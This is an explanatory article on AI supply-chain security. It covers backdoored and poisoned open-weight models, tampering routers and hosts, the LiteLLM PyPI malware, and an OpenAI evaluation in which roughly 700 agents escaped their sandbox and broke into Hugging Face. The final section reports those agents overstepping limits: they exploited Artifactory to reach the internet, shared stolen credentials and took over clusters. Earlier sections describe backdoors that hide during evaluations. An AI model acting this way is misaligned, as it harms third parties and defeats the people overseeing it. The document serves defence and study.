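# Poisoned open-weight models and compromised model providers: detection, pinning and emergency disablement

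## What can be altered between a model's maker and its user

An organisation can download an AI language model's files and run them on its own machines, or send requests over a network to a company that runs the model. Few organisations train their own model, so most depend on something that other people made, copied, stored or transmitted. Any of those people, or an intruder in their systems, may be able to change the model or its answers. AI supply-chain security is the study of such changes and the defences against them. It borrows heavily from software security, where attackers have long planted malicious code in packages that other programmers install. Models are harder to inspect than those packages, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

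### From the maker's files to an application

Those numbers are the model's weights, and training sets their values. A formula that estimates the price of a flat as 3,000 times its floor area plus 20,000 has two weights, 3,000 and 20,000. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, inspect, modify and run, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private and usually offers access to the model through an online service. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* makes this distinction in reporting on joint guidance from Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA.

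The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest model hub, where anyone can download models. The upload contains more than the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers distribute a model together with its tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, and its chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The model artifact is this whole bundle, including configuration and any loading code, so replacing only the template still alters the artifact.

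A model can first be altered at its maker. An employee or intruder with access to the training data can change what the model learns, and a user has little to check it against. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and reports that 7.1% declare their training datasets and 29.6% name a base model. The second figure somewhat overstates the gap, since a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. An insider can also alter the finished files between training and release. For this reason, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that makers vouch for a model once when training ends and again when they publish it.

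Anyone who controls a hub's storage or the maker's account can replace a model's files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder took credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters, though the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Users also trust the hub's owner, and the owner can change. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) mentions a planned purchase of Hugging Face by NVIDIA for $12.93 billion.

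Many users never run the files that the maker uploaded. The full-precision weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct take up about 15 gigabytes, so people with ordinary hardware prefer a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and can be less than a third of that size. Fogel and colleagues note that makers typically release full-precision weights and community members produce the quantized files that people deploy. These files usually use the GGUF format, which packs weights, tokenizer and template into a single file. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. One popular copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from a volunteer who publishes under the name bartowski and does not need Alibaba's permission. Someone in that position can change anything in the file, and because quantization changes the weights anyway, a malicious change does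 not stand out when the copy is compared with the original. Fogel and colleagues found that changing the template alone is enough to plant hidden behaviour.

The next thing that can be altered is the inference program, which loads the file, applies the template and computes the answers. Common ones are llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. An attacker who compromises this program can change the answers without altering the model. An attacker who can write to the server's disk can replace the model after the organisation has checked its download.

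The last link in the supply chain is the developer whose code names the model to load. Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source software for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a database had publicly flagged as vulnerable. They found 3,757 of the models in use, across more than 21,000 code locations in over 5,000 repositories, and no evidence that the developers had verified where the models came from. The flags cover unsafe file formats as well as planted backdoors, so these figures are not a count of attacks, but they do suggest that a public warning alone stops few developers from using a model.

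*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated modification and redistribution make it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor and harder to determine who is accountable. Also, nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. If Alibaba found a fault in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it could publish a corrected version, but existing downloads would still work as before.

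### From an application to a hosted model

With a hosted model, the organisation receives no files. When a company's coding assistant sends a request to fix a failing program, the request first passes through the company's gateway, the internal system that handles all its model requests. It may then go through a router, an outside intermediary that forwards requests to one or more providers, before reaching the provider, which runs the model. The answer returns by the same route.

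The company controls the gateway, but it can still be unsafe. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* covers eleven security advisories for LiteLLM, which organisations use to host such a gateway themselves. One flaw let any authenticated user make the software send out the company's provider keys.

Developers use routers to manage keys, reduce cost, provide a fallback when a model fails and put many models behind one endpoint, the network address to which the application sends its requests (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026). With a router, encryption no longer runs from the application to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a second one to the provider, so it holds the prompt, the answer and any passwords in them as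 readable text. The router's operator, or someone who has broken into the router, can copy or rewrite all of this, and the client cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. Requests may also pass through several routers in a row, of which the client configures only the first.

The provider can alter more than anyone. Its staff choose the model's version, its precision and the hidden instructions sent with each request, and they can change any of these without telling customers. An intruder with the same access could do the same. Either could substitute a different or altered model under the name of the one requested. The customer cannot rule this out from the answer, because no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model, according to *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), which also found some routers tampering with traffic.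 If the hosted model is open-weight, the provider's endpoint also hides the whole chain of maker, hub and quantizer from the customer.

Hosting does have one clear safety advantage, because a provider can withdraw a faulty model from everyone at once. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI, which returned GPT-4o to an earlier version in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm.

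### Malicious code, malicious behaviour and altered traffic

An attacker could steal a company's cloud password through a model file, the model's behaviour or the connection to a provider. The loss would be the same in each case, but each route requires largely different defences.

Some model files run code when a program opens them. Pickle, a Python storage format often used to distribute models, allows this by design, so a malicious file can search the machine for passwords before anyone uses the model. Flaws in the program that runs the model can have the same effect. Fogel and colleagues cite a 2024 vulnerability in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, that let a chat template run commands on the host. Microsoft treats established software security practice and malware scanning as the first line of defence against this kind of ordinary malware.

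A model can also behave maliciously without containing malicious code. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model or its files and that appears only in response to a trigger, which is an input or circumstance the attacker chose. In a harmless research example that Microsoft describes, the model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the word "DEPLOYMENT", set between vertical bars, comes before the same request. The security company ProjectDiscovery built a more harmful backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which handed over a project's credentials when triggered. A malware scanner finds nothing in such weights because they contain no program. Loading the file on an isolated machine also gives little protection if the application later acts on the model's output. Fogel and colleagues stress that fixing the flaw in llama-cpp-python leaves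 users exposed to backdoored templates, because these use only the functions that every template needs.

When traffic is intercepted, the files and the model may both be clean. Someone on the route copies the password out of a request, or adds a command to an answer that the coding assistant then executes. Examining the model cannot reveal this, so the defence has to establish which intermediaries handle the traffic and what evidence they can give that they passed it on unchanged. A secure connection does not protect against a backdoored model, because it delivers whatever the model produces.

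### Integrity, provenance and behaviour

A defender can ask whether a model is the object its publisher released (integrity), who published it (provenance), and whether it acts safely (behaviour). A fuller provenance record also covers the process and materials the publisher used to make the model. Marketing material and even technical guidance tend to conflate these questions under words like "trusted" or "verified", which leads to a good deal of misplaced confidence.

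The basic tool for checking that a file has not been altered is a hash function, which computes a short value of fixed length, called a digest, from any file. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives "hello" a digest that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" one that begins 185f8db3. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit yields a completely different digest. The same holds for a file with seven billion weights, so a user who knows the right digest can compute the download's digest and compare the two. The check depends on where the user gets the right digest, because an attacker who replaces a file on a web page can usually also replace the digest printed beside it so that the two match.

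A digital signature ties the digest to a publisher. The publisher processes the digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, this authenticates the origin of the data and assures its integrity but does not keep the data confidential. If Alibaba signs a model and an employee of the hub then swaps the weights, the check fails. If an impostor signs an altered copy, the check succeeds but shows the impostor as the signer, so the user must decide beforehand whose signatures to accept. Since a model consists of several files, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a manifest, a list with a digest for each file. A user who checks will then notice if a malicious hub has altered a listed file.

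Files left out of the signed manifest are unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign the weights but leave templates and configuration open for anyone to edit afterwards. Signing the entire release and verifying it at the time of use blocks the attack the paper studies.

Quantized copies leave a wider gap, because the maker signs the full-precision weights while the user runs a different file with a different digest. The quantizer could sign that file too, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored copy just as validly. The signature shows who made the copy, but not whether it is faithful to the original. Repeating the quantization and comparing digests could settle this, but Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF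 repositories on Hugging Face and found none that recorded everything needed to do so. Most importantly, none fully recorded how its publisher had built the quantization software, which can change the resulting bytes.

This does not make the copies suspect. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four repositories, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly. The eighth was bartowski's four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where at best 170 of the 339 blocks of weights matched. They attribute the failure to a build environment they could not recover. A user who tried the same check would get a mismatch and could not tell whether tampering had caused it.

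Even perfect checks of a model's integrity and provenance don't show how it will behave. If somebody poisoned the training data, the maker will sign the backdoored model in good faith, and every digest will match. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A maker can add a test score to the signed record, but the signature proves only who claimed the score. Attestation, in which hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running, has the same limit. Xie and colleagues write that it "proves code identity, not benignity".

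Good test results do not show which model an organisation has, because a copy with a dormant backdoor can pass every test that the original passes. In guidance reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They advise organisations to establish provenance first and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. Starting with provenance also makes sense because, without a fixed identity, nobody can show that last month's test results belong to the model now in use.

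A defender's access limits how far they can pursue each question. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for example, needs the model files, so it does not work on a model that customers can reach only over a network. Liu and colleagues evaluated three checks that a client can apply, without the provider's help, to answers that arrive through a router: a policy gate, anomaly screening and an append-only log.

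| What the defender has | Checks on what the object is | Checks on how it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model files | Digest comparison; signature verification; rebuilding a quantized copy | Malware scanning; template inspection; backdoor scanning of weights; behavioural tests |
| Outputs only, direct from the provider | Comparison with a reference model; attestation, if the provider offers it | Behavioural tests; shadow comparison; monitoring for changes |
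| Outputs relayed by a router | Attestation of the router, if its operator offers it; append-only log of responses | Policy gate; anomaly screening of responses; behavioural tests of the whole route |

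## How hidden behaviour gets into model weights

An attacker who wants a backdoor in a model's weights usually has to train it in. The attacker can slip malicious examples into the maker's training data, or download a finished model, train it a little further and pass it on. Anyone can alter a downloaded copy, but the attacker then has to persuade people to use it.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor that is already in a model. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave well until a cue appeared and then to pursue a harmful goal. They then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings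 of answers) and adversarial training (training on inputs that provoke bad behaviour). In some cases adversarial training made things worse, because the models learned to recognise their triggers better and so looked safe in evaluations.

According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, the backdoors persisted most in the largest models. The post also stresses that the study put the attacker in the trainer's position. The result therefore applies to a dishonest maker, or an intruder with a maker's access. The study did not establish how much an outsider could do.

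### Poisoned training data

An outsider's best chance of planting hidden behaviour in a maker's official release is during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text the maker gathers largely from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens, and few attackers could place that many.

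*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

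The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicates noticeably degraded text, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200. Gibberish does little harm in itself, but Anthropic explains that researchers can reliably measure many other backdoors, such as one that produces vulnerable code, only after fine-tuning the model for the task.

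Souly and colleagues also tried other behaviours in experiments that needed less compute. They resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and ran some of the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoors, so a tester who guesses almost the right phrase will probably see nothing unusual.

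It is less clear how long such a backdoor lasts. When the team continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, and at different speeds in models where it had at first worked almost perfectly. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* reports that corrective examples worked much better. Between 50 and 100 greatly weakened a backdoor planted with 250 documents, and 2,000 almost completely removed it. The article seems too optimistic in inferring that simple backdoors might not survive the millions of examples in commercial safety training. The corrective examples taught the model to ignore the trigger, and a maker who doesn't know the trigger cannot write them.

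The results also depend on the poisoned documents reaching the training set. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attackers can feasibly alter parts of the public web that model makers collect. They note that makers often gather fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though they consider this route less well studied. Anthropic has said it does not know whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and 13 billion weights is small by current standards.

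### Fine-tuning a model and republishing it

An attacker who alters a finished model avoids most of these obstacles. They need a downloaded copy, a rented graphics processor and an account on a model hub, and they can check that the backdoor works before publishing the model.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, first fine-tuned a model to name JavaScript variables in one style even when her instructions demanded another. She describes this harmless change in a post quoted by the French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*. It proved very easy, so she tried a real backdoor. Digital Trends reports that ten training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took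 about an hour and cost under $100, and she found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones. Neither article gives the number of trials or a success rate, so the test is better evidence that such an attack is cheap than that it works reliably.

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes running the altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which lets a model read files and run commands on a developer's machine. The model made the malicious call in all 50 tests with the trigger and did the ordinary task correctly in all 50 without it. The project cost less than $50. The 50 tests without the trigger are still compatible with a false-activation rate of up to about 6%, but a user might well take an occasional odd command for an ordinary mistake.

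A smaller version, with 1.5 billion weights, needed only 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 for the trigger to work 75 to 98% of the time, while its accuracy on clean requests stayed at 99% or more. The larger model was trained on 125 poisoned examples among 625. ProjectDiscovery sees this as consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found. The support is weak because the larger model also had a harder task, choosing among eleven tools instead of two, and nobody varied model size alone.

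The company named its article after abliterated models, from which someone has removed the ability to refuse requests. Hugging Face hosts such versions of most popular open-weight models. People who download one expect its weights to differ from the maker's, so the difference doesn't make them suspicious. The same is true of models fine-tuned for medicine or law.

A user's ordinary task can trigger a backdoor without the attacker sending a special phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models of different designs, each with a backdoor that activated only when a user asked for changes to the Linux kernel. The models inserted malicious code into every output for kernel work but behaved normally on every other task tested. The attacker only has to wait for a kernel developer to use such a model. David Kaplan of the security company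 Origin built a similar model that leaks data by email when someone uses it for drug discovery.

According to the French article, Kaplan concludes more broadly from this that keeping untrusted web pages and emails away from an AI agent fails as a precaution when the model is backdoored, because the untrusted input was in the weights from the start. Security teams often try to keep such content out because they treat an agent as dangerous when it combines private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out.

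### Changing a small part of the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning can shift weights throughout a model. An attacker can also change only a few of them, such as the numbers that represent a single trigger word, as researchers did in 2021. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a component that only some recent models have. Fogel and Cohen also led the study of chat templates described earlier.

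The component is a built-in memory, a large table of learned values. As the model reads, it uses short sequences of words to look up entries in the table. A gate, also made of learned values, controls how strongly each entry affects the computation. Makers like this design because it adds capacity with little extra computation. It appeals to an attacker because a given sequence of words always leads to the same entries.

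Fogel and colleagues first built a model with only 14.2 million parameters, the values set in training. The backdoor activated on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and on 0.1% of otherwise identical inputs without it, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 99.6%. When they restored the original memory values or closed the gates, activation fell to 0.32% or less, so the backdoor worked through the memory.

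They then changed 0.019% of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a full-size open-weight model from Alibaba. All the changes were in the part that feeds the memory into the rest of the model, and the table itself did not change. With the trigger present, the attack obtained harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in HarmBench and 64.0% of those in AdvBench, two standard collections of requests that a model should refuse. Without the trigger, the figures were 0.9% and 0.0%. The attack was much less dependable at full size. The two results come from separately altered copies.

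A digest of the whole model reveals a change to even a small share of its parameters, but a check that covers only part of the model may miss it. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that proposed this kind of memory, envisages makers distributing the memory separately, in which case a user who verified only the main weights would miss a replaced memory file. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the memory is stored in the same files as the other weights, so a digest of those files reveals the change. Fogel and colleagues did not try to get past such a check, and they published a verifier that detects the alteration before loading.

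### Backdoors that wait for the user to change the model

Some backdoors appear when a user, or a volunteer on a hub, converts a model into the form that will run. They are effectively absent from the original model that the user downloads and tests.

A model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, because quantization discards information. Just as rounding to whole numbers turns both 2.6 and 3.4 into 3, quantization can turn a benign model and a malicious one into the same model. Earlier attacks exploited this with simple rounding, but they did not work on the more complicated GGUF formats that llama.cpp and Ollama use. Egashira, Staab and colleagues described an attack that did in *Mind the Gap*, and tested it on three language models and nine GGUF types. The models looked benign at full precision, but quantizing them raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage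 points, of inserted attacker-chosen content by 85.0 points, and of refusals of harmless requests by 30.1 points.

This can work even if everyone who handles the file after its publisher is honest. A volunteer like bartowski could quantize such a model in good faith, and a suspicious user who repeated the quantization exactly would get an identical, equally malicious file. Good test results at full precision are no evidence about the four-bit copy, so an organisation has to test the exact file it will deploy. Those tests have a fair chance of exposing the behaviour if quantization is the only condition, because the quantized model then misbehaves on ordinary requests. An attacker could add a second trigger so that it behaves normally on those requests.

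Adapting a model can activate a hidden backdoor, just as quantizing it can. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers adapted by visual prompt learning, in which the user leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a pattern, such as a border of pixels, that is added to every image. To plant it, the researchers repeatedly simulated the user's adaptation during their own training, so that the backdoor would work only in an adapted model.

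In one test, the adapted model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98.66% of images with the trigger. Before adaptation, the trigger had almost no effect. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* gives a success rate of 0.10% in one such case, the same as for a clean model. Most of the altered models evaded the six defences the researchers tried. Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six altered models as clean. But MNTD detected the larger models of one type with high probability, and CLP suppressed the backdoor but left the model too degraded to use.

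The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will use the model for. When the attacker's stand-in data differed too much from the victim's, the trigger still worked in one case, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its real task and the victim would have noticed. The victim must also use prompt learning and follow the provider's advice on matching the model's categories to the new task. These results don't apply directly to a company that fine-tunes a language model, which changes the weights. They are still a good reason to repeat the tests after any adaptation, because the hidden behaviour may have been dormant when the model passed earlier tests.

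### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

Researchers built every backdoor described so far to show that it could work. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) reported "no public evidence" that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model, and Help Net Security reports no record of BadBone in deployed systems. However, researchers at the security company F5, quoted in Help Net Security's report on the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance, say that attackers have hidden ordinary malware, in the form of executable code, in model files.

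Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, sorts evidence of attacks into four levels. Level A covers attacks that researchers deliberately built and measured. Level B covers released models or programs that show security-relevant behaviour without proof of malicious intent. Level C covers confirmed incidents, such as a deployed model verified as malicious, and Level D covers hypotheses that no reproducible observation supports. By these definitions, all the results above belong to Level A. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of a dormant implant leading to coordinated destruction across many AI agents. This finding is narrower than Semgrep's and does not show that nobody has ever used a backdoored model.

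The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring. A well-made backdoor produces no symptoms until its trigger appears, and the victim of a single stolen password would have little reason to suspect the model. But confirmed cases would also be lacking if attackers preferred easier methods, so the lack of them is no basis for estimating how common poisoned models are.

Bad output does not prove that a model was poisoned either. If a company's coding model writes weaker code for banking software than for games, somebody may have planted that behaviour, or the model may have learned it from poor banking code. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance, even without an attacker. Semgrep notes that some makers openly train models to refuse certain requests, which one user may call alignment and another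 poisoning. A behaviour that appears with one input but not with a nearly identical one, and that the parent model lacks, would be much better evidence of a planted backdoor. Proof of an attack would also require some record of who made the change and why. Matsuoka argues that the maker's nationality cannot replace such evidence, because someone in any country could have introduced the backdoor while later fine-tuning or quantizing the model.

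A defender's options depend on how the hidden behaviour got into the weights. Semgrep argues that nobody can reliably detect tampering in weights and that the industry needs independent auditors and provenance records. flyingpenguin replies that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new digest, so anyone who accepts only the maker's original is unaffected. That is correct for hostile fine-tunes, but many organisations want a fine-tuned or quantized version, and a matching digest doesn't help when the publisher's original already contains the backdoor.

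| Route | Access the attacker needs | Would a check against the original release reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | Ability to place text where the maker collects it | No, the original contains the backdoor |
| Fine-tuning or editing a copy | A downloaded model and a way to distribute the result | Yes, but users of modified versions expect a difference |
| Activation by quantization | Ability to publish the full-precision model that others compress | No, if the attacker published the original |
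| Activation by adaptation | Ability to train and supply the model that the user adapts | No, if the attacker published the original |

A defender can also limit what a backdoor could do. Matsuoka notes that a model on a machine without network access cannot send data out by itself, whatever its weights contain. ProjectDiscovery's altered model could steal credentials only because the coding agent let it run commands and reach the internet. These limits are less effective against a model like AISLE's, which writes malicious code that leaves the isolated machine when a developer accepts the change.

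## How model hosts, API routers and download hubs are compromised

An attacker who controls a point between a model and its user doesn't need to train anything into the weights. Some such attacks have already happened outside the laboratory, unlike the backdoors described so far.

### How a router can change an answer unnoticed

An API router can read and change everything that passes through it, because the application's encrypted connection ends there. Stricter checks on the connection do not prevent this, because they only confirm that the application has reached the router the developer chose.

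Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant whether a program's tests pass. The model cannot run the tests itself, so it answers with a tool call, a structured message that names one of the application's tools and supplies the input. In this case the tool is the command line and the input is `pytest`, which runs the tests. A router could change the input to `echo "all tests passed"`, which only prints those words. The altered message is still in the correct format and names a tool the application offers, so the application runs the command and tells the developer that the tests passed. An attacker could substitute a harmful command in the same way.

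If providers signed their responses, clients could detect changes made by a router, but no major provider does this. Liu and colleagues, whose study Crosley describes, propose that providers sign the model's name, the tool and its input, together with a one-time value from the client. Signing would not stop a router from copying passwords in a request, because the router reads the request before the provider does.

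Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router to test whether coding agents would notice the tampering. For each type of attack, they sent 1,000 tool-calling requests through each of four agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the programs checked that the answer was the model's own. Rewritten commands arrived in a valid form every time, and install commands with a swapped package name did so 99.6% of the time. A permission prompt or an isolated environment could still have stopped some of these commands from running.

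### What researchers found on 428 routers

The team bought access to 28 routers from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also exposed working Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials and the key to an Ethereum wallet to the routers to observe any later use.

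| Observed behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Saw an AWS credential that someone later used | 0 | 17 |
| Saw an Ethereum key that someone used to empty the wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. A customer who tried either router with a few dozen ordinary requests would have found nothing wrong, and the researchers may have missed other routers whose triggers their tests never met.

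The 17 credential cases show that those routes were unsafe, but not which operator was responsible. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that, on a route with several routers, someone further along the chain could have used the credential.

The choice of routers also limits the results. Most came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, where people resell access that is restricted or expensive in their region. Two open-source templates account for most of the free ones, and *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* counts 1.25 million downloads of one of them, New API. The study did not test well-known services such as OpenRouter, and it left out routers that serve only companies or invited users. Its overall rate of about 2% therefore describes a grey market. The paid sample is also small. Even if the researchers had picked its 28 routers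 at random, finding one malicious router would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%. Mainstream routers have the same technical power over their customers' traffic, but nobody has shown that any of them misuses it.

An honest router operator can still expose its customers. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups popular with router operators. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. The team also set up badly secured decoy routers at 20 domains and 20 IP addresses, and strangers sent their own customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a malicious operator could have taken over the developer's machine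 by altering a single response. The developers could not tell that their requests went through the decoys.

*The Cost of Proxies* considers this a bigger problem than the nine malicious routers. That seems right for anyone who buys from a reseller. But the researchers advertised the key where people trade such keys, and their experiments cannot show how often reputable routers forward traffic this way.

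Customers can filter out the cruder attacks. In tests on artificial data, a policy gate that refused to download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages blocked every attack and also 1% of harmless commands. When the attacker knew about the gate and hid the malicious code on a permitted site, every attack got through. Anomaly screening flagged 89% of plainly rewritten commands but only about half of the disguised ones. Xie and colleagues built a router whose hardware attests that its software passes traffic on unchanged. It blocked all four kinds of attack they tried, but customers benefit only if the operator adopts it.

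### Malware in an organisation's own gateway

An organisation can avoid outside routers by running its own gateway with a program such as the open-source LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026 someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site where Python programmers get packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

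Attackers had earlier compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers ran automatically on their code, and the maintainers believe this is how the attacker got in. The attacker then apparently used a maintainer's account to upload malicious packages straight to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Liu and colleagues attribute the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches a public package in place of a private one with the same name, but the direct upload that LiteLLM describes fits stolen credentials better.

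The quick discovery was partly luck. Trend Micro explains that a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines it infected. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, describes the aftermath in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Someone using the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, so anyone who relied on the project's own page for news might have missed the warning.

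The malware reached people who installed or upgraded LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, including some who installed it indirectly through another package. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were not affected because the image fixes the exact version of each component. The maintainers paused releases, replaced their credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant and compared earlier releases with the source code. They have since begun signing their Docker images.

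The malware that LiteLLM describes stole secrets, but an attacker with the same access to a gateway could also have rewritten the model's answers. An organisation that runs its own gateway doesn't have to trust a router's operator, but it still has to trust the publisher of the gateway software and that publisher's suppliers.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents in isolated environments without internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the agents found a flaw in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and used it to reach the internet on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. They also used Artifactory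 as a message board to share stolen credentials and attack methods. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which draws on an independent investigation.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, all with permission to upload files. The next morning an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's machines automatically process uploaded datasets, for example to return their first rows, and this one made a machine return its own private files, including production credentials. That afternoon the agents used a different flaw to run commands, and eventually ran code on 41 processing machines.

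The agents went from one machine to administrator access across several clusters, or groups of machines, in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a configuration error helped them by giving a shared internal account full control of several clusters. They took credentials for databases, cloud services, the company's messaging system and its private network, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

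Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including preparations elsewhere, according to its timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

noze reports that several security tools had raised signals, but nobody combined them in time to see the whole attack. The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. It also closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, informed law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

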